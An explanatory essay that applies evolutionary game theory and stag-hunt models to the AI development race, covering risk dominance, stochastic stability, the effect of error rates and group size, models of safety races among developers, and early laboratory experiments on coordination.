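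The promise to admit evaluators is the riskiest of these statements to make, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from evaluators. It could also help rivals trust each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its latest capabilities, since it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But Amodei wrote that his plan does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and the evaluators' task is to check safety practices and commitments. A company could admit them and still develop as fast as before, unless it had also accepted a limit on its speed.

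Rivals also have reasons to doubt the motives behind a call for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. China had even more reason for doubt. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei asked the US to slow down while widening its lead through controls on chip exports. A government that planned to race would also want those controls.

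The order of decisions may weaken the statements further. In Charness's experiment, talk was much less effective when the sender had already acted. AI companies had made large commitments before September. xAI, for example, had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, Outlook India reported. Unlike the students in the experiment, though, a company can still change course after it speaks, and its rivals will remember whether it did.

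Public statements can still help by making the danger common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on without end. In the electronic mail game, private messages never achieve this, however many arrive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, writing that it helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. But even with that common knowledge, companies can still doubt that the others will restrain themselves.

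Giving something up is harder to fake. In a follow-up essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The newsletter writer thezvi judged the record mixed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Anthropic sometimes did the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes did not. Anthropic made this kind of sacrifice when it postponed pre-training, since a company determined to race would have been especially reluctant to lose the time.

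## Why do evolutionary models select the risk-dominant outcome?

In an evolutionary model, a population plays the same game repeatedly. Players usually choose the action that has earned the higher payoff, without considering each other's beliefs or promises, and occasionally choose the other action by mistake. In the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0), the population spends almost all its time racing in the long run, because it takes fewer mistakes to move it from joint restraint to joint racing than to move it back.

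### Adjustment without mistakes

In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, restraint has the higher average payoff when x, the share of members that restrain, is above two thirds. This threshold equals the belief threshold q*, but it applies to a share of the population instead of a belief.

In the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of populations that make no mistakes, an action spreads faster the more its payoff exceeds the population's average. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, derives the general equation for two actions. With the payoffs of the running example it becomes

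dx/dt = 6x(1 − x)(x − 2/3).

The last factor determines the direction of change. If x starts above two thirds, restraint spreads until everyone restrains, and if it starts below, racing spreads until everyone races. Populations that start with 70 and 60 per cent restraint therefore end at opposite outcomes and stay there.

Both outcomes are also *evolutionarily stable*, the biologist John Maynard Smith's term for a strategy that, once everyone uses it, cannot be displaced by a small group using another. Whether a few racers enter a population of restrainers or a few restrainers enter a population of racers, the newcomers earn less than the majority and die out.

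Evolutionary stability concerns a single small disturbance, after which the population has time to recover. Foster and Young (1990) argued in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that this does not capture long-run stability when random disturbances keep coming, because several may arrive together and push the population across the threshold. They therefore introduced *stochastic stability*. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends there does not approach zero as the rate of random disturbances approaches zero. They showed that this differs from both evolutionary stability and being an attractor (a state to which an undisturbed population returns), and that one can calculate which outcomes are stochastically stable.

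Foster and Young published in a journal of theoretical biology. In January 1993, the economics journal *Econometrica* published two papers that used stochastic stability to choose between the equilibria of games like the stag hunt.

### Twelve players who sometimes err

The first of these models, from *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), has a finite population in which everyone plays everyone else in each period. The state of the population is z, the number of players who choose restraint. After each period, more players adopt the action with the higher average payoff, so z rises if restraint did better and falls if racing did. Then each player, with a small probability ε, switches to the other action by mistake. This probability is the same in every state and for switches in either direction.

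The model doesn't specify how fast players adjust. The arithmetic is simplest if they all switch at once to the action with the higher payoff, and if each faces the same mix of opponents, which is nearly true in a large population. With 12 players, restraint then has the higher payoff when more than 8 restrain, and racing does when fewer than 8 restrain.

Suppose all 12 players restrain and one races by mistake. That player's payoff is about 7.7 while the others get about 9.2, so it returns to restraint in the next period. The same happens after two or three errors. After four errors, only eight players still restrain, and both actions have the same payoff, 6.67. With five or more racers, racing has the higher payoff and the remaining players switch to it.

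If instead all 12 players race, about 8 have to choose restraint by mistake at the same time to reach the tipping point. If only seven did, they would earn about 5.8 each and the five remaining racers about 6.3, so all 12 would be racing again a period later.

| Starting point | Restrainers at the start | Restrainers at the tipping point | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint | 12 | 8 | About 4 |
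| Joint racing | 0 | 8 | About 8 |

### From errors to long-run odds

When errors are rare, the population spends nearly all its time at one outcome or the other. Over a long history it must leave joint restraint as often as it comes back, so

(share of time at joint restraint) × (chance per period of leaving it)
= (share of time at joint racing) × (chance per period of leaving it).

The odds in favour of joint racing are therefore the chance of leaving joint restraint divided by the chance of leaving joint racing. If a population at the tipping point counts as having left, the first chance is roughly the probability that 4 of the 12 players err, and the second is roughly the probability that 8 do. There are 495 ways to pick 4 players out of 12 and also 495 ways to pick 8, so the two probabilities are

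495 × ε⁴(1 − ε)⁸ and 495 × ε⁸(1 − ε)⁴.

Dividing the first by the second gives odds of [(1 − ε)/ε]⁴, which is close to ε⁻⁴ when ε is small. These odds favour joint racing by roughly 6,600 to 1 at an error rate of 10 per cent, about 96 million to 1 at 1 per cent, and about a trillion to 1 at 0.1 per cent. Rarer errors make both kinds of upset less likely, but they reduce the chance of 8 errors much more than the chance of 4. The waits between upsets may be far longer than any real race.

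Mailath and colleagues proved the general result for games with two players, two actions and identical positions, in which a player that abandons either equilibrium alone does strictly worse. If the population is large enough, the share of time it spends with everyone taking the risk-dominant action goes to 1 as ε goes to zero. In the running example, if μ(0) stands for the long-run share of time with no restrainers at all, then

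μ(0) → 1 as ε → 0.

Joint racing is then the only stochastically stable outcome, even if all the players restrain at the beginning, because the starting point affects only which outcome comes first. If ε is exactly zero, however, players make no errors, and a population that starts with joint restraint keeps it forever.

The risk-dominant outcome takes more errors to upset. In a population of n players, it takes about n(1 − q*) errors to upset joint restraint and about nq* to upset joint racing. Joint restraint is therefore harder to upset when q* is below one half, which is also when it is risk dominant. In these models, this threshold comes from the sizes of the two basins of attraction rather than from a player's uncertainty about its rival.

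The theorem requires a large population because no player meets itself. If z of the 12 players restrain, a restrainer has z − 1 restraining opponents and a racer has z, so racers do slightly better than the approximation implies. Under the exact payoffs, which Miękisz sets out, restraint does better only if 10(z − 1) exceeds 8z + 4(11 − z), which means z must be above 9. Upsetting joint restraint still takes 4 errors, but upsetting joint racing takes 10, so the long-run odds in favor of racing are of order ε⁻⁶. Moving the tipping point by one player makes almost no difference in a population of thousands, but in a very small one it can make racing the long-run outcome even where restraint is risk dominant.

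### When both actions have the same worst case

Mailath and colleagues found that the population selects the cooperative, payoff-dominant equilibrium if both actions have the same *security level*, which is the lowest payoff an action can give.

In a stag hunt, the security level of restraint is S. Racing pays either T or P, and P is always above S, so the two strategies can have equal security levels only if T equals S. The gain from matching restraint, R − T, then equals R − S, which is larger than the lone-restraint loss, P − S, because R exceeds P. Joint restraint is therefore risk dominant as well as payoff dominant when the security levels are equal.

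If T fell from 8 to 0 in the running example, q* would fall from 67 to 29 per cent. Among 12 players, it would then take about 4 errors to move the group from joint racing to joint restraint, and about 9 to move it back.

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a game of this kind, since a mismatch is equally bad for both drivers. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, proved a similar result for populations choosing among standard arrangements, such as forms of contract, when people get nothing if they fail to agree. The arrangements that survive in the long run are efficient, meaning that no alternative would give everyone more.

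An AI race is unlikely to meet this condition, because T is usually at least as large as P and therefore above S.

### Learning from a sample of the past

In the second of the 1993 papers, *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players know much less. They have no common knowledge and only a little rationality, and each responds to incomplete information about what others did before. Young called this process *adaptive play*, and *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) describes it in detail.

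The game has two roles, such as buyer and seller or, in an AI race, developers in two rival countries. Each role has its own population. In every period one player from each population plays, and the record covers only the last m plays. Each player looks at k of those plays, picked at random, assumes that its opponent will show restraint as often as players in the opposing role did in the sample, and chooses its best response.

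Suppose at first that nobody makes mistakes. If both sides have shown restraint in each of the last m periods, any sample shows only restraint, so the next players show restraint too. Joint restraint has then become a *convention*. *The Economics of Convention* (Young 1996) describes a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Joint racing can become a convention in the same way. Which convention emerges depends on history, and more restraint in the early record makes joint restraint more likely.

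Players are certain to reach one of the two conventions eventually if their samples cover a small enough part of the record. Young proves that there is a number of periods M and a positive probability p such that, whatever the record looks like, the players have at least a chance p of reaching a convention within M periods. The chance that they have not reached one after rM periods is therefore at most (1 − p)ʳ, which goes to zero as r grows.

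Samples have to be incomplete because two players who see exactly the same history can fail to coordinate forever. Bokrantz illustrates this with a game in which one player should yield and the other should not. If both players know the whole record, and in every past period both yielded or both refused, they draw the same conclusion and make the same choice again. With different samples, one may yield while the other does not.

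Now suppose that players occasionally make mistakes and that each looks at 6 past plays of the running example. Under a convention of restraint, a player must see 2 races among the 6 plays before racing is as good as restraint. If two developers on one side race by mistake in successive periods, a developer on the other side whose sample includes both races may race too, and so may its successors while the two mistakes remain in the record. Developers on the first side then see those races in their own samples and start racing. The population can reach the convention of racing this way with no further mistakes. The reverse change takes 4 mistakes, because a player must see restraint in 4 of the 6 plays before restraint is as good as racing.

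The proportions are again one third and two thirds, and joint racing again prevails as mistakes become rare. Young proved that in any two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria, an equilibrium can be stochastically stable only if it is risk dominant or tied for risk dominance. The result fails in some larger games.

### Resistance and trees

To find the stochastically stable convention in a more general game, Young compared the number of mistakes needed for each possible move between conventions. The *resistance* of a move is the smallest number of mistakes that can cause it. One can draw each convention as a point and each move as an arrow labelled with its resistance.

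Young defines a *tree* for a given convention, called the root, as a set of arrows that provides exactly one route to the root from every other convention. No arrow leaves the root. The resistance of a tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. The root's *stochastic potential* is the lowest resistance of any of its trees, and the stochastically stable convention is the one with the lowest stochastic potential.

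With only two conventions, each has a single tree with a single arrow. For the 12 players above, the tree for racing is the arrow from restraint to racing, with a resistance of about 4. The tree for restraint is the arrow from racing to restraint, with a resistance of about 8. Racing has the lower total resistance, so it is stochastically stable. A tree's total resistance measures how hard its root is to reach. With two conventions, the one that is easier to reach is also harder to leave, because reaching one means leaving the other.

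The method works because of a formula by the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, which both 1993 papers rely on. To find the share of time a system spends in a state, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the moves in each tree rooted at that state and adds up the products. A move that needs 4 mistakes has a probability of order ε⁴, and one that needs 3 has a probability of order ε³, so a tree made of these two moves contributes a term of order ε⁷. As ε goes to zero, the term from the tree with the fewest total mistakes outweighs all the others.

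With three conventions the cheapest route may be indirect. Young's example concerns who owns the property in a marriage: the husband, the wife or both. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other spouse, joint ownership is worth 3 to each, and couples who cannot agree get nothing. Here resistance is the share of one sex that must depart from custom before the other sex has reason to follow:

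| Move | Resistance |
|---|---|
| From one spouse's sole ownership to the other's | 1/6 |
| From either sole ownership to joint ownership | 1/4 |
| From joint ownership to either sole ownership | 3/8 |

The tree with the least resistance for joint ownership goes from one form of sole ownership to the other and then to joint ownership, for a total resistance of 1/6 + 1/4, or 10/24. For either form of sole ownership, the lowest total is 1/6 + 3/8, or 13/24. Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable. Sole ownership is easier to dislodge because the spouse who gets a payoff of only 1 has so much to gain from a change.

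### How the two models compare

| | Mailath and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays | One population, everyone against everyone | Two roles, one player from each per period |
| State of the system | The number of restrainers | The last m plays |
| What players respond to | Average payoffs in the latest period | A random sample of k past plays |
| When errors add up | In the same period, if players adjust at once | While they remain in the record |
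| Payoffs | The same for everyone | May differ between roles |

Young's model can cover unequal rivals by giving them separate roles. Suppose A's threshold is two thirds, B's is one quarter, and players in each role sample 12 plays. Players in A's role become willing to race after seeing the other side race 4 times, while those in B's role would have to see 9 races, so upsetting joint restraint takes at least 4 mistakes. Players in B's role become willing to restrain after seeing 3 cases of restraint, while those in A's role would have to see 8, so upsetting joint racing takes at least 3. Joint restraint takes more mistakes to upset, so it is stochastically stable.

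In general, with a sample of k plays, leaving joint restraint takes about k × (1 − the higher threshold) mistakes, and leaving joint racing takes about k × the lower threshold. Joint restraint is therefore harder to leave if the two thresholds add up to less than 1. Harsanyi and Selten's comparison of Nash products gives the same test.

In both models, players respond only to the past, so nobody shows restraint in order to encourage others to do so later. Errors are rare, independent of each other and unrelated to what is at stake. Young suggests that an error can also represent an experiment, which for an AI developer might be a new chief executive trying a slower pace. But in these models, an experiment with restraint is equally likely whether joint restraint has a much higher payoff than joint racing or only a slightly higher one.

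These assumptions matter because some models with other rules for sampling or matching do not select the risk-dominant outcome. Bokrantz explains that in a model by Hurkens, players may count the same past mistake several times, and both conventions survive. In a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo, players meet a single opponent before adjusting, and according to Miękisz, the model selects the payoff-dominant outcome if the population is large enough.

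### Why a higher R may change nothing

A population can spend most of its time at an outcome that pays everyone 4, even though another would pay everyone 10, because no player can bring about joint restraint alone. A player that restrains by mistake while everyone else races receives S, not R, so the size of R gives it no reason to continue restraining.

The number of errors needed to upset each outcome depends on q*, which R affects only through R − T. The table below shows the effect of raising R in a large population, with P fixed at 4 and S at 0.

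| R | T | R − T | Errors that upset joint restraint | Errors that upset joint racing | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 33% of players | 67% of players | Joint racing |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 33% of players | 67% of players | Joint racing |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 33% of players | 67% of players | Joint racing |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 50% of players | 50% of players | Tie |
| 14 | 8 | 6 | 60% of players | 40% of players | Joint restraint |

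In the third row, the payoff from joint restraint is 25 times that from joint racing, yet joint restraint is no harder to upset than in the first row. In the last row the ratio is only 3.5, but T is still 8, so a player that abandons joint restraint loses 6 rather than 2. Raising R by 4 is therefore enough to change the long-run outcome if T stays the same, while raising R by 90 has no effect if T rises by the same amount.

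## Do long-run evolutionary results apply to a single race among a few actors?

The models of Mailath and colleagues and of Young describe behavior over an unlimited number of periods as the error rate approaches zero. An AI race may last only a few years and involve a dozen companies or just two governments. A company that slows down or speeds up also usually does so deliberately rather than by mistake. These differences limit how far the models' results apply to such a race.

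### How long is the long run?

In the 12-player version of the running example, joint racing ends only when about 8 players restrain by mistake in the same period. If the error rate is 1 per cent, the chance that 8 particular players all err together is 10⁻¹⁶. Any 8 of the 12 will do, so the average wait is about 21 trillion periods. If a period is a day, that is about four times the age of the universe.

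| Error rate | Average wait to leave joint restraint | Average wait to leave joint racing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 periods | 290,000 periods |
| 1% | 215,000 periods | 21 trillion periods |
| 0.1% | 2 billion periods | 2 × 10²¹ periods |

With daily periods and an error rate of 1 per cent, joint restraint would last almost 600 years on average. Racing prevails in the long run only because it would last even longer. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an established agreement to collapse within a decade unless errors are common.

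Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish four spans of time. In the short run, a population stays near its starting point. In the medium run, it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run, it may reach an equilibrium, and which one depends on where it started. Random shocks move the population between equilibria often enough to make its history irrelevant only in the ultralong run, which is the span that theorems about stochastic stability concern. A real AI race would end long before then, most likely at the equilibrium nearest to where it began.

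The wait can be much shorter if players interact only with a few neighbours. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines play in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, but that evolutionary forces may determine it when each player meets only a few others. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains the result with players arranged around a circle. Suppose each of the 12 players faces only the player on either side. A player with one racing neighbour does better by racing, because racing is risk dominant. If one player races by mistake, its neighbours may follow before it corrects itself, and racing may then spread from neighbour to neighbour around the circle. The wait for this is of order 1/ε, or about 100 periods at an error rate of 1 per cent, regardless of the number of players.

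The circle does not speed up the reverse change in the same way. Two adjacent racers keep each other racing, and racing spreads back out from them, so escaping it takes at least 6 errors among the 12 players. Ellison's result therefore gives little reason to expect a quick change among companies that are already racing.

Fast convergence may not apply to the leading AI companies, since they all compete with one another. In Montanari and Saberi's *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, play converges quickly on poorly connected networks, such as those where players meet only those near them, and slowly on well-connected ones. Some experimental evidence also suggests that small closed groups behave differently from circles. In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) had people repeatedly play a three-player coordination game. Fixed groups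 quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* reports the same contrast, and found that larger neighbourhoods on the circle made no difference in the long run. A handful of AI companies looks more like a fixed group, but the companies have already been racing for years, and the people in these experiments had no such history when they started.

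### With two players, one error is enough

Suppose the only players are two governments, and each chooses its best response to the other's last move. Both show restraint until A races by mistake. B's best response is now to race, and A's is to return to restraint. They end up in joint racing if B reacts first and back in joint restraint if A does. A single mistaken act of restraint during joint racing can lead to the same two outcomes. One error is therefore enough to upset either equilibrium, so counting the errors needed to leave each one does not select between them.

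If both actors always react at the same time, they swap actions and remain mismatched until another error occurs. Over time, they spend half of all periods mismatched, a quarter both showing restraint, and a quarter both racing, whatever the error rate.

This result holds for any stag-hunt payoffs. A player with one opponent sees either 0 or 100 per cent restraint, and the belief threshold always lies between the two. Lowering S from 0 to −34 would raise the threshold from 67 to 95 per cent, but one error would still be enough to shift play in either direction.

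For a group of any size in which not everyone reacts at once, Weidenholzer's formulas give the number of errors needed. One multiplies the number of opponents each player has by 1 − q* for leaving joint restraint, or by q* for leaving joint racing, and rounds up. In the running example the results are:

| Players | Errors to leave joint restraint | Errors to leave joint racing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
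| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 |

With three players, racing is again the more likely long-run outcome in the model. At an error rate of 1 per cent, at least one player errs about once in 34 periods, and two err together about once in 3,400. Small groups change equilibria more often than large ones, so the long wait for a change is a weaker objection to applying the result to them. But the odds in favour of racing fall from about 96 million to 1 to something like 100 to 1.

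Memory can restore the selection even with two players. In Young's model, players respond to a sample of past plays, and the number of people in each role does not affect the calculation. Suppose a government looks at two of its rival's past moves and sees one race and one act of restraint. The observed rate of restraint is 50 per cent, below the threshold, so the government races, whether the two sides had previously been racing or holding back. One error can therefore upset joint restraint, while upsetting joint racing takes two. With samples of six moves, it takes two errors to upset joint restraint and four to upset joint racing, as in the larger populations of the previous section.

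Memory has the same effect as a population, because it turns a single yes-or-no observation into a proportion that can fall on either side of q*. It also brings back the long wait to leave an equilibrium. With samples of six and an error rate of 1 per cent, it takes on the order of 10,000 periods to leave joint restraint and 100 million to leave joint racing.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

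Both 1993 models assume that errors are equally likely at every outcome. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that the models' results depend heavily on this assumption. Economists often interpret errors as experiments, and Bergin and Lipman asked why players who already receive the highest payoff would experiment as much as players stuck at a worse equilibrium.

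Suppose each of the 12 players in the running example errs with probability ε when racing is the best response, and with the smaller probability εᵃ (a > 1) when restraint is the best response. Leaving joint racing still takes 8 errors, so its probability is of order ε⁸. Leaving joint restraint takes 4 of the rarer errors, so its probability is of order ε⁴ᵃ. If a is above 2, joint restraint is harder to leave and becomes the long-run outcome. An error rate of 1 per cent under racing and one in a million under restraint would be enough, since a would then be 3.

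Their theorem is far more general. For any adjustment process without errors, and any long-run prediction consistent with it, some set of small error rates, which may differ between states, brings long-run behaviour as close to that prediction as one likes. The prediction could be always restraining, always racing, or spending 70 per cent of the time at one and 30 per cent at the other. Selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium therefore depends on what is assumed about the errors, not merely on their presence.

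However, the selection reverses in the limit only if the two error rates shrink at different speeds. If errors were always ten times rarer under restraint, the chance of 4 of them would fall by a factor of 10,000, but the ratio of ε⁴ to ε⁸ outgrows any fixed factor as ε goes to zero. Bergin and Lipman acknowledge that someone who accepts that the error rates differ only by a fixed factor could call the 1993 results quite robust.

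But real error rates do not go to zero, and at ordinary rates a fixed factor between them can matter a great deal. If the 12 players err 10 per cent of the time under joint racing and 1 per cent under joint restraint, they spend about 42 per cent of the long run in restraint. If the second rate is 0.5 per cent, that share rises to about 92 per cent. A local version of the model is less sensitive to such differences. Weidenholzer reports an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that when the risk-dominant action can spread from neighbour to neighbour, it prevails under almost any pattern of errors if the population is large enough. The argument therefore does not cover a race among a few companies.

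### When departures are deliberate

An AI company that breaks an agreement to show restraint usually does so deliberately. It may think the danger is smaller than its rivals do, suspect that one of them is already racing in secret, or have found a technique that makes a lead far more valuable. These reasons change its beliefs or payoffs, so unlike a player in the models, it does not return to restraint in the next period.

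The waits are much shorter if departures last, because they can then accumulate. Suppose each of the 12 players has a 1 per cent chance per period of permanently abandoning joint restraint. On average, four will have done so after about 38 periods, compared with 215,000 when four errors have to coincide. If players instead permanently leave joint racing at the same rate, eight will have done so after about 102 periods, compared with 21 trillion. Joint restraint is still easier to upset than joint racing, but the waits differ by a factor of less than three instead of a factor of millions.

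Deliberate switches between restraint and racing are also unlikely to be equally common in both directions. In the running example, a player loses 2 by abandoning joint restraint alone and 4 by abandoning joint racing alone. Bergin and Lipman mention an argument, adapted from the game theorist Roger Myerson, that errors that lose a player more should become rare more quickly, which here would make racing even more persistent. In their own example, players at the worse equilibrium may experiment in the hope of reaching the better one, which would have the opposite effect. Anthropic's postponement of pre-training might be such an experiment. Which effect is stronger depends on how far ahead the players look.

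The models also leave out coordinated moves. They treat errors as independent, so 8 players are extremely unlikely to switch at once, but a treaty would switch them together. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of an agreement that moved all 12 players to restraint, the average wait would be a century. A technical breakthrough that tempted every company to race could end joint restraint just as suddenly.

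### Imitators and muddlers

The result also assumes that players adopt the action that would do best against the whole population. It can reverse if they copy success instead. *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) models players who are randomly paired anew each round and then favour the action that actually earned more on average. As errors become rare, this process selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

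Weidenholzer explains the mechanism with a simpler rule, under which everyone copies the player with the highest payoff. Suppose all 12 players are racing and two restrain by mistake. They have a 1 in 11 chance of meeting each other, and if they do, each gets 10 while everyone else gets no more than 8, so all the others copy them. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the average wait for such a change is about 1,700 periods. To upset joint restraint, at least 6 players have to race at once, because with fewer, at least two restrainers would meet and still get the highest payoff. The loss from restraining alone barely matters, since nobody copies the players who suffer it.

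Imitation leads to joint restraint only if the group is large enough for two restrainers to succeed while others fail. Weidenholzer states the result for six or more players. With only two players, who always meet each other, a player that races by mistake gets 8 and its restrained rival gets 0, so both race in the next round. One error is therefore enough to end joint restraint, while ending joint racing takes two, so imitation leads the pair to racing. With four players, both changes take the same number of errors.

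Binmore and Samuelson dropped the assumption that players reliably find the better action. Their players, called "muddlers", occasionally compare their latest payoff, which is partly luck, with a fixed aspiration level. A player whose payoff falls short abandons its action and usually copies a randomly chosen player. Once a single mutation has introduced the other action, chance and imitation can lead the rest of the population to switch to it. In an example with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected wait for such a switch fell from about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods in the model of Mailath and colleagues to about 300,000.

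Muddlers sometimes reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium even when it is not risk dominant. In the 1993 model, a population leaves an equilibrium by jumping across its basin of attraction in one period, so only the width of the basin matters. Muddlers have to cross it step by step, so how strongly payoffs push them back also matters. If players who restrain together are almost never dissatisfied, the first steps away from joint restraint are very unlikely.

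The running example is close to the boundary between joint restraint and joint racing. Suppose the chance that a player gives up its action after reviewing it falls steadily from 100 per cent at a payoff of 0 to zero at a payoff of 10. A large population then ends up in joint restraint under Binmore and Samuelson's formula, despite the threshold of two thirds. But if players also have a 10 per cent chance of giving up their action for reasons unrelated to the game, such as a change of management, the population ends up in joint racing.

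### Evolutionary models of the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of model to AI. It simulates 100 developers who meet in pairs to race for supremacy in some field of AI. At each step of the race, a developer either spends resources on safety precautions or ignores them and moves faster. A developer that ignores them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. After their races, developers tend to copy those who did better, and occasionally one tries something new.

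When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Leaving out those smaller earnings, let s be the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one and p the probability of disaster. Measured in units of what two safe developers each get by sharing the prize, the payoffs are R = 1, T = 2s(1 − p), P = s(1 − p) and S = 0. Joint restraint is better for both developers than joint racing if R exceeds P, which means

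p > 1 − 1/s.

Han and colleagues use risk dominance to determine which behaviour prevails. Restraint is risk dominant if R + S exceeds T + P, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these two values lies what they call the dilemma zone, where safety would be better for everyone but unsafe development prevails. Only part of this zone is a stag hunt, because R exceeds T only when p is above 1 − 1/(2s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the ranges are:

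| Probability of disaster | Type of game | What prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Racing is better for both | Racing |
| 33–67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing |
| 67–78% | Stag hunt | Racing |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Restraint |

The dilemma zone grows when more than two developers compete in each race, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins. When supremacy is far off and the earnings from each step matter more, developers in the model may instead take fewer risks than would be best for everyone.

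Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks of up to 1,024 developers. A grid, where each developer had four or eight neighbours, changed the results very little. Unsafe development fell markedly on networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence the whole population by focusing on a few developers.

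These models best fit an industry where many firms compete in many markets and can see what works for others. The long-run frequencies the models produce have no direct meaning for a few laboratories pursuing one decisive lead. If unsafe developers make up 90 per cent of the long-run population, it does not follow that a particular race has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe. The learning process also requires losers to survive and copy the winner's strategy in the next race, which they cannot do if supremacy in AI is final.

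The result also depends on population size. Han and colleagues' formula for how imitation spreads compares restrainers with racers in a mixed population, and in a small population a racer faces noticeably more restrainers than a restrainer does. With 100 developers and unsafe ones 1.5 times as fast, restraint prevails once the chance of disaster exceeds 78 per cent. With five developers, the threshold is 85 per cent. With two, the formula compares only the payoff from racing against a restrainer (T) with the payoff from restraining against a racer (S), so racing prevails unless disaster is almost certain. These higher thresholds arise because the players judge an action by whether it beat their rival, and a company that cares about its own payoff has no reason to judge actions that way.

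The comparisons of R, T, P and S that set the boundaries of the dilemma zone still apply to two laboratories, because they don't require a population or a long run. The lower boundary compares two payoffs, and the upper boundary is the test for risk dominance.

### The belief threshold in a single race

None of these objections applies to the belief-threshold argument, because it concerns one decision by one player. In the running example, a company that thinks its rival is less than two thirds likely to restrain itself should race, even if it will play only once. The argument does not depend on anyone making mistakes or imitating others.

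In the evolutionary models, play eventually reaches the risk-dominant outcome wherever it starts. In a single race, risk dominance only shows which action is better for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to race or show restraint, and a company with good evidence about its rival has no reason to assume even odds. If inspections made the company 80 per cent confident that its rival would show restraint, its expected payoff would be 8 from restraint and 7.2 from racing, even though joint racing would still be risk dominant.

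### Do model releases repeat the game?

AI companies decide how fast to go with each new model, so a race could consist of many plays. Suppose companies make this decision four times a year for ten years, which gives 40 plays, and each company errs 1 per cent of the time. With 12 companies that start in joint restraint, the chance that four err in the same play at some point is about 0.02 per cent. With three companies that start in joint restraint, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one errs at some point, which could be enough to end restraint. If the three start in joint racing, two would have to err in the same play to move them to restraint, and the chance of that is only about 1 per cent.

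The rounds of an AI race also differ from one another. In the evolutionary models, payoffs stay the same from period to period, but a company that races today may start the next round with a lead, and more capable AI systems may be more dangerous. A disaster or a decisive lead would end the series.

Repeated releases give companies a reason to restrain now in order to influence what a rival does later, which neither 1993 model allows for. Suppose B judges A by its last six releases, all made at racing speed, and chooses its best response. If A now restrains, restraint becomes B's better choice after five releases. A loses 4 points on each of those five, or 20 in all, and then gains 6 on every later release because both restrain. By the ninth release, A is better off than if it had continued racing.

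This works for A only if the race is still open by then. Han and colleagues included developers who start out safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous step. When the final prize mattered more than the earnings from each step, these developers prevailed against unsafe opponents only if the risk of disaster was as high as unconditionally safe developers needed, because one slow step at the start was enough to lose the prize. They did better than unconditionally safe developers when the race was long, the earnings from each step mattered more than the prize, and unsafe developers were rarely caught.

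## What do people do in stag-hunt experiments as payoffs and risks change?

Economists have run stag hunts in laboratories since the early 1990s, usually with students playing for small sums of money. In experiments where players can't send messages, they see the payoffs and choose between two actions with neutral names such as 1 and 2, one of which corresponds to restraint. Players usually change opponents between rounds, which limits the benefit of building a reputation.

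### Early experiments

In the first such experiment, which Cooper and colleagues published in 1992, the threshold was 80 per cent and restraint almost disappeared. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024), which collected data from ten experiments, reports that 57 per cent of players chose restraint in the first of 22 rounds, 7 per cent halfway through, and almost nobody by the end. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had similarly found in 1990 that players soon settled on the minimum effort in a game where everyone's earnings depended on the lowest effort anyone in the group chose. Dal Bó and colleagues write that these early results led to a strong belief that risk dominance was the key to behaviour in such games.

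Straub's 1995 experiment produced less one-sided results. He ran five games with different payoffs, each with ten people and nine rounds. When the threshold was one third, all ten players showed restraint by the eighth round. Nine out of ten also did so when the threshold was two thirds, as in the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0), even though joint racing was then risk dominant. Restraint disappeared only in the games with thresholds of 75 and 80 per cent.

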